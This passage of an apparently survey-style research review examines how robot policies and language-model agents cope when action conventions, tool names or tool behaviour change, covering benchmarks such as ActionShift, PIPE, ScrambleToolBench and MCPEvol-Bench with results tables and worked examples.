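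Scale remained difficult, and the method's success fell sharply on unseen combinations. The simulated controller completes only part of each commanded movement. Attri's scale estimates from recordings of the same picking task were typically about 0.6 times the true values. An arm that moves less than expected may therefore have a smaller scale or just a weak controller, and its motion alone may not show which.

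If commands use the gripper's frame of reference and the gripper has turned, one output moves the arm along several of the base's axes at once. A method that pairs each output with a single axis can't represent this. In a later version of the benchmark with a true rotation, the method that keeps a belief over listed candidates still identified the frame and succeeded in 90 to 99.7 per cent of episodes.

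### Why knowing the convention does not fix a delay

In the long-delay split, the oracle picked up the cube in only 2.7 per cent of episodes, succeeded at pulling in 32.2 per cent, and never stacked the cubes. The oracle can correct the order, sign and scale of a command, but it cannot make the controller execute the command earlier. The policy had learned to choose commands for the arm's current position, but the arm has moved by the time a command takes effect.

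For example, suppose the gripper has to move right from 0 to 5 cm and stop there. The policy outputs +1 (move 1 cm right) when the gripper is left of the target, −1 (move 1 cm left) when it is to the right, and 0 at the target. Without a delay, the gripper arrives in 5 steps and stops. With a delay of 2 steps, the policy outputs 0 when the gripper reaches 5 cm, but two earlier +1 commands have yet to run, and they carry it to 7 cm. When it returns to 5 cm, two −1 commands have yet to run, and they carry it to 3 cm. It then swings between 3 and 7 cm forever.

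An agent that remembers its last two commands can avoid this. When the gripper is at 3 cm with two +1 commands waiting, the agent can work out that the gripper will be at 5 cm when the next command takes effect, so it outputs 0. The gripper stops at the target after 7 steps.

Attri trained a new policy on this principle. The policy receives its last four commands along with the usual observation, and the delay in each training episode is 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. When the oracle translated the other conventions, the policy succeeded in 52.8 per cent of long-delay episodes at picking and 41.5 per cent at pushing. With a belief over the nine candidates instead of the oracle, it succeeded in 36.0 per cent at picking and 38.7 per cent at pushing. The new policy and the belief are both necessary. With the same belief, the original policy succeeded in only 2.2 per cent at picking.

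The new policy is worse at picking when there is no long delay. *ActionShift baselines*, the published collection of the benchmark's trained models, reports a success rate of 0.715 for it in the seen split, where the original policy reached 1.000 with the oracle. This may be because the observation doesn't include the length of the delay, so the policy has to compromise between different delays. In a test with one random seed, a version trained with gradually increasing delays kept a success rate of 0.950 in the seen split but reached only 0.455 in the long-delay split.

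### Hidden conventions and hidden physics

The learned identifier in the table above, whose failure is Attri's reason for studying hidden conventions separately, follows UP-OSI, an earlier method for hidden physical properties such as mass and friction. A network observes recent movement, estimates the hidden quantities and passes on its estimate. Attri trained such a network on 96 conventions and tested it on 12 others. *ActionShift baselines* lists its accuracy for each field:

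| Training movements | Channel order | Sign | Delay | Relative or absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Guessing the sign would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the network learned almost nothing about it. If errors on the six axes were independent, a network with an accuracy of 0.55 would get all six signs right only about 3 per cent of the time. A wrong sign sends the arm in the opposite direction, whereas a slightly wrong estimate of most other hidden physics, such as an object's mass, usually makes the motion only slightly wrong.

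The network still failed in almost every episode when given more evidence. A version that accumulated observations over the episode identified the delay with an accuracy of 0.92 after 15 steps, but its accuracy on channel order stayed near 0.35. It succeeded in 0 of 200 episodes in one test and 2 of 200 in another. A version with six probes succeeded in at most 1.5 per cent of episodes. Attri explains that the response to six outputs with a possible delay has 12 unknown directions, and six test pulses can reveal at most six of them.

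However, these failures may come from the network's design rather than the kind of problem. The belief without probes also learned only from the arm's movements, and it reached 0.929 because it had a list of candidates. Attri's dataset tool had no such list, only the possible fields and values. When the tool had to pick the best fit on 90 recordings of the picking task, its accuracy was 0.80 for the channel order and 0.84 for the signs. Half of those recordings used random movements, so the comparison with the network is not exact, but it suggests that the movements contained much of the information and the network failed to extract it.

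A simple method from the study of physical systems can also identify some interfaces without any candidates. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, tested published robot policies in simulation after rotating the robot's base frame. They made six test movements, one in each direction along three axes, and fitted a matrix M that converts commands into displacements. M_0 is the same matrix for the robot used in training. Multiplying each translation command by

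C = M⁻¹M_0

gives the displacement that the policy would have produced on the original robot. If the new robot moves half as far along every axis, for instance, C doubles the commands.

With the frame rotated by 15 degrees, four policies that output relative actions succeeded in 18 to 74 of 120 episodes without the correction and 87 to 114 with it. In principle, the same calculation would undo swapped or reversed translation axes, though Hwang and colleagues did not test this. Their task was easier than Attri's because the robot returned to the same starting position before every test movement and its commands had no hidden delay.

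The same experiments suggest that how hard a change is to handle depends little on whether it affects the interface or the physics. One of the policies, π0.5, normally executed 50 actions between observations of the scene. When Hwang and colleagues halved the controller's gain, so that it responded more weakly to each command, success fell from 108 to 23 of 120 episodes. Observing the scene after every 10 actions raised success to 109, because the policy could detect that the arm had fallen short and move it further. With the frame rotated by 30 degrees, more frequent observation raised success only from 3 to 29. A change of scale can therefore behave like a mild change in physics, but a change of frame needs an explicit correction.

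One adapter can also handle both kinds of change. In *SPACE* (2026), the policy predicts how far the gripper should move, and a separate adapter finds the commands that produce that displacement on the particular robot. The method remained robust when the researchers changed the controller's gain and update rate, which are part of the interface, and when they changed the payload, which is physical.

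ActionShift gives a good reason to test hidden control conventions separately, because a method that works for hidden mass or friction can fail completely on hidden conventions. It does not show that these conventions need a different kind of theory. A stronger comparison would train the same network on the same four tasks to identify an equal number of hidden physical quantities, some of them discrete.

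### What the success rates depend on

All of ActionShift's results come from simulations of four tasks with cubes, using policies that output relative gripper movements. The policies receive the state of the scene directly, so they don't have to infer cube positions from camera images. Most results are based on 600 episodes, which keeps the random error small, but those episodes cover only two conventions per split. A success rate of 0.987 is therefore a precise estimate for those two conventions but much weaker evidence about the billions of others.

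The "unseen" split is also easier for some methods than its name suggests. An adapter with nine candidate conventions can only choose from its list, and its success rate at picking was about 0.98, so the list probably included the unseen conventions or close equivalents. The unseen conventions were new only to methods that had to learn from training examples. In a real deployment, someone would have to write the list, and it would omit any fault that nobody had thought of.

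General-purpose models may supply some of this knowledge themselves. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot without robot-specific training. The model received camera images and, after every movement, was told how far the gripper was from the requested position. It was tested on eight versions of a task that required picking up a named object. It succeeded on all eight under the normal convention and on four when the researchers reversed the coordinate axes. In one of those four successes, the model wrote that its estimate of forwards and backwards had been reversed.

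The model received no list of candidate conventions, but the tool's description showed the permitted range of coordinates, which changed with the axes and could have served as a hint. The researchers chose the eight versions because the model could solve them under normal conditions, so some of the four failures might have occurred without the reversal.

In ActionShift, the convention stays fixed throughout each episode, so the adapter never has to abandon a belief that used to be correct. Plain Bayesian updating could be slow to do this. Suppose each step multiplies the odds of the true convention over a rival by 50. After 20 steps, the odds against the rival are 50²⁰ to 1. If the interface then switches to the rival, it takes another 20 steps of equally strong evidence just to make the two equally probable. An adapter that assumed a 1 per cent chance of a switch at every step would favour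 the new convention after two steps, because the rival's probability before each observation would never be far below 1 per cent.

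## Language-model agents whose tools are renamed or revised

In the last of the robot experiments above, GPT-6 Astra moved the arms by calling a tool whose description it could read. Most language-model agents act this way. The software around the model, called its harness, gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for calling it. The model writes a call as text, such as "click[xx-large]" on a shopping site. The harness parses this text, runs the matching code and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call.

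Several texts can lead to the same action, so the agent's policy depends on the harness as well as the model. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, write the probability of action a in state s as

Π(a|s) = Σ_(y: d(y)=a) π(y|c(s))

Here c(s) is the text the harness makes from the state s, y is a text the model could write, and d(y) is the action the harness runs in response. The sum covers every y that leads to action a. A change in c or d can therefore change what the agent does even if the model stays the same.

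ActionShift gave its robot policies no information about a new convention. For a language-model agent, c(s) includes the tool descriptions, which can explain a change, omit it or describe it incorrectly.

### Renaming actions without changing their effects

The renaming test mentioned at the start is called PIPE and comes from *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. It covers 16 environments from two benchmarks, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. The environments include household chores described in text (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), databases and the shopping site WebShop. Each agent attempts the same tasks with the original action names, with synonyms ("navigate to" for "go to"), and with meaningless symbols (z1, z2 and so on).

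A software layer shows the agent the new names and translates its calls back to the old ones before they reach the environment. It rejects calls that use the old names. Several reviewers checked that the synonyms chosen as new names did not make tasks easier or harder.

If s₀ is the score with the original names, s₁ with synonyms and s₂ with symbols, the gap score is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀

A negative gap means that renaming hurt the agent. (The paper also gives a definition with the opposite sign, but its tables use this one.)

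The researchers were mainly interested in agents fine-tuned on recorded trajectories. To make such an agent, developers record a stronger model doing the tasks and train a smaller model to write the same calls. If every recording uses the same tool names, the smaller model can learn when to write "click" without learning to read its description. The AgentLM models below learned from AgentBench recordings, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-14b learned from AgentGym recordings.

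| Agent | Environment | Original | Synonyms | Symbols | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b, fine-tuned | WebShop (AgentBench) | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 | −57.4 |
| AgentLM-70b, fine-tuned | Database | 42 | 2 | 13.3 | −34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | WebShop (AgentBench) | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | WebShop (AgentBench) | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | −18.5 |
| Qwen3-14b | ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 50.5 | 49 | 45 | −3.5 |
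| Qwen3-14b, fine-tuned | ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 55 | 44 | 36 | −15 |
| Qwen3-14b | SciWorld | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-14b, fine-tuned | SciWorld | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 | −21.2 |
| Qwen3-14b | WebShop (AgentGym) | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-14b, fine-tuned | WebShop (AgentGym) | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 | −6.0 |

The fine-tuned agents usually lost more than the others when the names changed, but fine-tuning taught them more than the names. On AgentGym's WebShop, it raised Qwen3-14b's score by 79 points with the original names and by 72 to 75 points with the new ones. On SciWorld, the gain shrank from 27 points to 14 with synonyms and 4 with symbols. On ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised the score by 4.5 points with the original names but lowered it by 5 and 9 points with the new ones, so a developer who tested only with the original names would have chosen the worse agent for a renamed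 interface.

GPT-5-mini was not fine-tuned on these recordings, yet its score on AgentBench's WebShop fell to 1.25 when the new names were symbols. On AgentGym's version, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either set of new names, although the agent never called an old name there. A large gap therefore does not prove that an agent has memorised the names it saw in training.

Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. The film and weather environments have only 20 tasks each, so one task is worth 5 points. An untrained Gemma3-4b scored 40 on the film tasks with the search tool's original name, 55 with a synonym and 75 with a symbol, although a meaningless symbol should not help.

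### Calls to names that no longer exist

In one WebShop episode, the harness had replaced "click" with "press". A fine-tuned agent tried to click on a filter, got an error message with the instruction to use "press", and then tried to click on a size. In ALFWorld, an agent kept writing "go to" after similar messages. These errors resemble the stale action tokens of in-context agents, but the habit comes from training rather than from the agent's record of the current task.

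Such calls were most common on SciWorld, which has 26 actions, the most of any AgentGym environment. The fine-tuned Gemma3-4b called old names an average of 13.2 times per task when the new names were synonyms and 14.3 times when they were symbols. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14b averaged 3.9 and 5.3. Models without this fine-tuning made almost no such calls. The main exception was Gemma3-4b in a database environment, where the old "name" was the usual marker that opens a block of SQL code. It used that marker 6.9 times per task, a habit it could have picked up from ordinary programming text.

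The researchers suggest that agents memorise tool names when they have to learn many tools from few examples of each. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily prevent this. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a tool for looking up map coordinates got a slightly longer name. In the failed cases, agents trained on demonstrations and agents trained by reinforcement learning both called the tool by its old name.

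Rejecting the old names shows whether an agent can do without them, but not whether it prefers them. To measure preference, the researchers offered each action under its original name and a synonym at the same time, with identical effects. They then computed Interface Reliance:

IR = exp( (1/K) Σ_k log[ (n_ori,k + α) / (n_syn,k + α) ] )

K is the number of tasks, n_ori,k and n_syn,k are the numbers of times the agent used original names and synonyms in task k, and α = 1 avoids division by zero. A value of 3 means the agent used the original names about three times as often as the synonyms. Every agent did the tasks twice, once with the original names listed first and once with the synonyms first, in case it favoured whichever came first.

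The formula is a geometric mean, which keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result. Suppose an agent uses a synonym once in one task and original names 20 times in another. The two ratios are 1/2 and 21. Their arithmetic mean is 10.75, almost all of it from the second task, while their geometric mean is 3.2.

On SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Interface Reliance from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4b and from 0.79 to 3.94 for Qwen3-14b. But the measure does not reliably predict which agents will fail. AgentLM-70b had an Interface Reliance of 9.91 on AgentBench's ALFWorld, where its score fell from 50 to 45 with one set of new names and to 35 with the other. On AgentBench's WebShop, its Interface Reliance was 0.93, which means no preference for the old names, yet its score fell from 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and to zero with symbols. An agent that makes hardly any valid calls can also have a value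 near 1, since (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1, which may explain the WebShop result. The ALFWorld figure also has little to do with the actions themselves, because the renaming there changed only the two labels that mark the agent's thoughts and actions.

More training sometimes reduces the problem. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on AgentBench recordings for eight passes through the data, its score on the database tasks at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones, but the gap later narrowed. In a similar run on SciWorld recordings, the gap persisted to the end.

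### What a good score under new names leaves open

PIPE is the converse of a test for action-semantics shift, because it measures how much an agent relies on particular words rather than how the agent responds when an action starts to do something else.

An agent that always read and trusted the tool descriptions would do equally well under all three sets of names. If "search" began to click while its description stayed the same, this agent would still call "search" whenever it wanted to search. An agent that ignored the descriptions and learned what each tool does from its results could handle both changes, but it would need more calls. The first agent would score at least as high on PIPE as the second. A low score is more informative about adaptation than a high one, at least when the agent repeats an old name after seeing the new one in an error message.

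Newer models may also be affected less by tool names than by the structure of a call. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the same 2,748 tasks with up to 32 equivalent sets of tool definitions. Software translated every call back into the original actions and compared these with the correct ones. Meaningless tool names hurt only the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Merging all of a domain's tools into one, with the action chosen by an argument, lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points in the nine open-weight models. Some earlier models failed almost completely when a single action required separate calls to open a transaction, enter each value and commit the transaction.

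The two closed models tested, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, did better than most, but the choice of definitions still changed each model's success by 32 points. With the fully merged definitions, some of the older models kept calling the tools by their original names. When the researchers accepted these calls, many of the failed tasks succeeded, so in those tasks the models had chosen the right action but written it in the wrong form.

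### The same tool with a new meaning

Sometimes a tool's description is updated when its meaning changes. In one experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), tools kept their functions but changed in details such as the units or allowed values of their arguments, and the descriptions gave the new rules. This is similar to the rescaled motor: if a tool starts to take metres instead of kilometres, the agent has to write 3,000 where it used to write 3. The paper's method for making models attend to the current description reduced errors in choosing a tool by 14 to 16 percentage points, but reduced wrong argument values by less than 1 point. Unit changes were the hardest kind. The models could apparently use the new description to find the right tool, but could not reliably convert the units.

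*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes the tool descriptions altogether. The agent has 28 tools for jobs such as listing files or testing a network, each named with a random identifier like "fn_3d8a", and it has to find out what each one does by calling it. An episode consists of five tasks of up to 100 steps each, and the agent keeps its record from one task to the next.

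In the version with drift, seven of the 28 identifiers exchange functions in a cycle before each new task, and the agent has to notice this from unexpected results. The earlier experiments with in-context models did not include such within-lifetime permutations.

| Model | Episodes completed, no drift | Episodes completed, drift | Actions per completed episode, no drift / drift | Calls to outdated identifiers per task, drift |
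|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 115.8 / 193.6 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.90 | 80.8 / 152.4 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.00 | 0.90 | 94.5 / 162.7 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 106.6 / 158.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 129.7 / 203.0 | 3.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.00 | 92.3 / none completed | 1.49 |

In the paper's most striking result, average completion fell from 93 per cent with ordinary tool names to 3 per cent when random identifiers were combined with drift, random failures and time limits. Drift alone lowered the average from 32 to 23 per cent. The averages understate drift's effect on capable models, because nine of the 15 models completed at most a tenth of the episodes even without drift. Each figure comes from 20 episodes, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.90 is only two episodes.

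The best models therefore recovered from the permutations, but they needed many extra actions. Toh and colleagues describe a cheaper method, which they call cycle tracing. Suppose identifier A used to read files, B searched them and C listed them. After a drift, A lists, B reads and C searches. An agent that wants to read a file can proceed as follows:

1. It calls A and gets a list of files. It remembers that C used to list files, so it tries C next.
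2. It calls C and gets search results. It remembers that B used to search.
3. It calls B, which reads the file.

Tracing a cycle of seven takes at most six extra calls, while trying the other identifiers at random takes about 14 on average. Each task requires four tools, and there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one of them has moved. The expected number of extra calls is therefore 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25 per drift and 17 over the four drifts of an episode. Claude Sonnet 5 used 78 more actions with drift than without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 72 more. With more reasoning, the models searched for longer but did not start tracing cycles.

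However, cycle tracing is guaranteed to work only if the agent knows what every tool did before. By the end of the first task, Claude Sonnet 5 had successfully used an average of 21.9 of the 28 tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.75. If an agent knows 22 tools, there is about a 14 per cent chance that it knows all the tools in a random cycle of seven. The agents could rarely have traced the entire first cycle, but they could have followed parts of it and filled in their table as they went.

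Giving an agent a separate, editable memory of tools and procedures raised task completion under drift by an average of 14 percentage points across four models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calls to outdated identifiers rose from 2.38 to 2.76 per task, so the memory did not always reduce reliance on old knowledge. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers rarely build version tracking into such memories.

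### Tools that return plausible wrong results

When a call in ScrambleToolBench runs a different function, the result usually looks different too, but some real tools return wrong results that look normal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs query a database) with small mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one mistake. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, which in one case was 691 times too large.

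These are faults and mismatches, and Dip and colleagues did not track whether the APIs had changed over time. But an agent faces the same problem when a tool changes without a new description, because the agent's requests no longer have the documented effect. In one experiment, the researchers altered a single filter name in the documentation of nine real APIs, and agents without protection gave wrong answers in 89.8 per cent of runs.

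A wrong count contains no sign that it is wrong, so the harness has to send further queries. Let N(F) be the count for a list of conditions F, and let F' be the same list without its last condition, C. On a working API,

N(F) + N(F' and not C) = N(F')

For example, suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples, of which 30 are from the liver. A working API returns 120 for all human samples, 30 for those from the liver and 90 for those from elsewhere, so the last two counts add up to the first. If the API ignores the condition on the organ, all three queries return 120, and the last two counts add up to 240 instead. The extra queries are probes in the same sense as for the robot arms, but reading from a database does no damage.

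Getting the agents to act on the evidence was the harder problem. The table shows wrong answers from seven open-weight models tested on a simulated catalogue with silent faults.

| What the harness does after a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% |
| Warns the agent and allows it to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% |

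The agents noticed the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but most agents still reported the number. When agents were allowed to give no answer, between 0 and 59 per cent of results were wrong, depending on the model. An agent may therefore detect that a tool has changed and still use its output as before, which a test that only checks whether the agent noticed would miss.

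Withholding the count prevents wrong answers, but the agent still rarely finds the right one. If no call makes the API apply the filter, the interface has no inverse, and the agent can only look for another way to get the answer or say that it doesn't know. In the experiment with altered documentation, where the correct filter name still existed, the full method reduced wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.3 per cent. Comparing each request with the API's published list of parameters worked equally well.

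### How often deployed tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured change in tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. In weekly tests over three months, the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent. The study also compared the published versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5 per cent had been modified by the latest version and 22.1 per cent had been withdrawn. Changes to tool descriptions were the most common, followed by the addition of new tools.

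These figures show that an agent's knowledge of its tools can quickly become out of date, but not how often a tool's behavior changes while its name and description stay the same. An agent at least gets an error when a server stops responding, and it can read a new description. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites similarly visible changes by the payments company Stripe, which renamed a parameter for settlement timing and replaced its methods for previewing invoices.

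Most benchmarks of changing tools also focus on visible changes. *Robust Function Calling* tests outdated examples in descriptions, renamed parameters and irrelevant extra tools, but doesn't change what the tools do. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents the data and tools of a simulated shop or airline as a graph, so that adding, removing or modifying a capability updates everything that depends on it.

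Liu, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark by using a language model to revise the code of 123 servers with 1,272 tools. Each round made one kind of change, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description, and was meant to preserve the original functions. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, then again after three and five rounds of revision, and another language model scored their attempts from 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, and Claude Opus 4.6's only from 7.15 to 6.77.

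Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by an average of 0.96 points, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing tools made little difference. One task was to find train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names, and the agent found all the trains. The revised description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked them up, searched only one station in each city, and missed the other trains, although its original call would still have worked.

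Liu, Hu and colleagues also ran three models on real older versions of 50 servers, where scores were 4 to 12 per cent lower than on the current versions. They take this as confirmation that real changes cause similar harm to simulated ones. But the agents did worse on the older tools in this test and on the newer ones in the simulation. Developers may have made their tools easier to use over time. In both tests the agents started each task with no memory of a previous version, so the tests compare how well agents use different interfaces, not how well they cope with a change.

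### Training again after an interface revision

Developers who revise a tool can retrain the agent to use it. Mu and colleagues studied the effect of such retraining on a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, using three simple web tasks, such as ticking the right checkboxes. In every state, a menu lists each available action with a one-letter code, and the model answers with a letter. The tasks are small enough that the best possible policy can be computed exactly.

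They split the agent's return J into two parts:

J = C − M

The ceiling C is the best return that any policy could get with the given interface. The mismatch M is what the agent loses because its policy, Π, differs from the best one, Π*:

M = τ/(1−γ) · E_s[ KL(Π(·|s) ‖ Π*(·|s)) ]

The average is over the states the agent visits, with later states discounted. J includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, and τ (0.1 in the experiments) sets the size of that penalty. For example, suppose the best policy picks the first of two actions 90 per cent of the time, but the agent picks the second 90 per cent of the time because their codes have been swapped. The KL divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, so with τ at 0.1 this one decision lowers J by about 0.18.

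Mu and colleagues first reassigned the letters without retraining the model. This permutation is announced, since the menu shows the new codes and the model only has to read them. The ceiling stays the same because a permutation can be undone. Success still fell from 85.0 per cent to between 57.1 and 68.2 per cent, depending on the new order, and the mismatch rose from 0.015 to between 0.110 and 0.148. The model also depended on the order of the fields in its input. Reversing that order, with every letter unchanged, reduced success to 19.2 per cent.

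They then revised the interface by adding actions that make two clicks at once. Two copies of the same model were trained further for 1,024 updates each, one with the old interface and the other with the new one.

| Model | Old interface: success / mismatch | New interface: success / mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.1% / 0.015 | 72.9% / 0.137 |
| Further training with the old interface | 83.4% / 0.015 | 75.7% / 0.146 |
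| Further training with the new interface | 78.3% / 0.051 | 88.2% / 0.019 |

Success fell by 12 points when new actions were added, even though every old action was still available and worked as before. Unlike an ordinary policy network, a language model takes the list of available actions as input, so a longer list can also change which of the old actions it chooses. This may also be why adding tools hurt performance so much in MCPEvol-Bench.

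The revision raised the ceiling by only 0.012 but the mismatch by 0.123, so the return at first fell by 0.110. Retraining raises the return above its original level once the remaining mismatch is smaller than the rise in the ceiling plus the agent's original mismatch, here 0.012 + 0.015, or 0.027. The retrained model's mismatch was 0.019, and its return was slightly above that of the original model with the old interface. Mu and colleagues repeated this with eight other interface switches that had at first lowered the return. A developer who tested only the existing model would have rejected all nine switches. After retraining, the seven that raised the ceiling gave a higher return, and the two that lowered it gave no gain.

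Retraining also lowered the model's success with the old interface from 85.1 to 78.3 per cent. This matters if both versions stay in use, for instance while customers upgrade at different times. Training on several interfaces at once may avoid the loss. When Liu, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on seven sets of tool definitions, success with the original set rose from 0.77 to 0.81, and success with the fully merged set rose from 0.36 to 0.79. Training on the original set alone raised success with the merged set only to 0.47. In a separate experiment with supervised training, the gains extended to new combinations of the changes the model had trained on, but not to new kinds of change.

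## What existing robustness suites change and what they leave fixed

Most of the tests described so far were designed specifically to change what an agent's actions do, or at least what they are called. An ordinary benchmark uses the same action interface in training and testing, so it can't distinguish an agent that has memorised what its actions do from one that would notice if they changed. Several newer suites change the environment, but they change actions in only a few ways.

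### Different agents with the same score

In the corridor of cells 0 to 10, with its start at cell 5 and its goal at cell 10, consider three agents and the number of steps each needs:

| Agent | Normal controls | "Left" and "right" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "right" | 5 | Never arrives |
| Outputs "right", but reverses its commands after a wrong move | 5 | 7 |
| Starts with a random command and learns from the result | 6 on average | 6 on average |

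A stationary benchmark measures only the middle column. It gives the first two agents identical scores no matter how many episodes it runs, even though one of them fails completely after a swap. It also ranks the third agent last, although that agent is the fastest after a swap. This problem is realistic, since Zeng and colleagues' navigation agent also took longer routes than its rivals when its commands worked almost as they had in training.

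### Environments with the same rewards

In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) formally study the related problem of what a trained agent still knows about its actions after training stops. For each action, the agent should be able to identify which variable the action changes directly, in what context, to what value and after what delay. They prove that rewards alone do not always determine the answers.

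The proof uses two small environments, each with two variables, U and Y, that start at 0. The reward is the value of Y, and only one action has any effect. We can think of the action as pressing a button, Y as a lamp, and U as a relay (an electrical switch).

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the button does directly | Turns on the lamp (Y = 1) | Turns on the relay (U = 1) |
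| What controls the lamp | The button | The relay, since Y always copies U |
| U and Y after a press | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Reward after a press | 1 | 1 |

Every policy earns the same rewards in both environments, so the best policies are also the same. But the button does something different in each. If the wire between the relay and the lamp broke, the button would stop working in environment 2 but not in environment 1.

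An agent that learned only from rewards can't know which environment it is in. More generally, suppose two environments produce the same training data but have different correct answers to a fraction ρ of the questions. The agent's answers then follow the same distribution in both. On each disputed question, an answer can be right in at most one environment, so the two error rates sum to at least ρ, and the larger is at least ρ/2. In the lamp example, the only question is disputed, so ρ = 1 and the agent can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss. A larger network doesn't help, because the training data doesn't distinguish the two environments. For a finite set of environments, an agent can answer every question correctly only if all environments that produce the same data also have the same answers.

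An agent that can see the relay as well as the lamp can solve this example, because U differs after a press. But observation is not always enough. Suppose an indicator light always matches the lamp. The button might turn on the lamp, which turns on the indicator, or it might turn on the indicator, which turns on the lamp. The agent sees both light up in either case. To tell the two apart, it needs another action that would affect one light without the other. Zhang and colleagues stress that such extra experiments can remove a particular ambiguity, and that rewards still have some use.

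The theorem also doesn't rule out detecting swapped controls from rewards. Swapping "left" and "right" changes which command is best, so an agent that kept learning from rewards could eventually discover the swap. The result matters for benchmarks because the same reasoning applies to agents as to environments. Here the data are an agent's scores on a stationary benchmark, used to predict whether it would notice a swap. The first two agents in the corridor have identical scores, but only one would notice, so any rule that makes this prediction from the scores is wrong about at least one of them.

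### Knowledge that is correct only for the old actions

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens to a trained model's knowledge when an action changes. They used TD-MPC2, a published agent that learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions, on three simulated control tasks: a running cheetah, a walking robot and a reaching arm. They pushed the actuators slightly in opposite directions and measured the difference in the results. A second network, trained to predict this difference from the frozen model's internal state, got the direction of the effect right 91.9 per cent of the time.

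The researchers then reversed one actuator, and the model's accuracy for that actuator fell to 5.7 per cent. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent, so the model was still predicting the old effect.

Retraining the second network on data from the changed robot raised the accuracy to 69.4 per cent but more than doubled the error on responses that had not changed. A more selective method checked, for each actuator, whether normal or reversed control fitted five test states better. It found the reversed actuator in all nine runs and raised the accuracy to 94.8 per cent, without affecting the other predictions. But it considered only two hypotheses, which assumes even more prior knowledge than the list of nine candidates in Attri's robot experiments. The test also measured only predictions, not whether the robot could still run or walk.

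In a similar test, a simple classifier applied to the last layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified how actions worked with a balanced accuracy of 0.958. Replacing the names of actions and states with neutral labels reduced this to 0.847, but it was only 0.583 on mechanisms whose delay had changed. As with the renamed tools in PIPE, good performance under new names did not guarantee good performance when the effects of actions changed.

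### Random noise and permanent swaps

When robustness suites alter actions, they often add random noise. If each command in the corridor has a 10 per cent chance of moving the agent the wrong way, an agent that always chooses "right" advances 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 cells per step on average, so it needs about 5/0.8 = 6.25 steps to reach the goal instead of 5. No other policy is faster, so the agent has nothing to relearn, whereas after a permanent swap the same policy never reaches the goal.

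Averaging helps with noise. Away from the walls, "right" moves the agent right in about 90 of 100 uses, so an agent that averages its results still learns the correct meaning. After a swap, "right" never moves it right, and averaging over a long record that includes results from before the swap only delays the agent in discovering the change.

Caution also helps with noise. Suppose there is a drop at cell 0 instead of a wall. With 10 per cent noise, an agent that always chooses "right" from cell 5 falls about once in 59,000 attempts, and each extra cell between the start and the drop divides the chance of a fall by about nine. After a swap, the agent falls every time, and starting further away only delays the fall.

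This limits what a common approach to robustness can achieve. Many robust methods look for the policy π with the best return in the worst case:

max_π min_(P∈𝒫) J(π; P)

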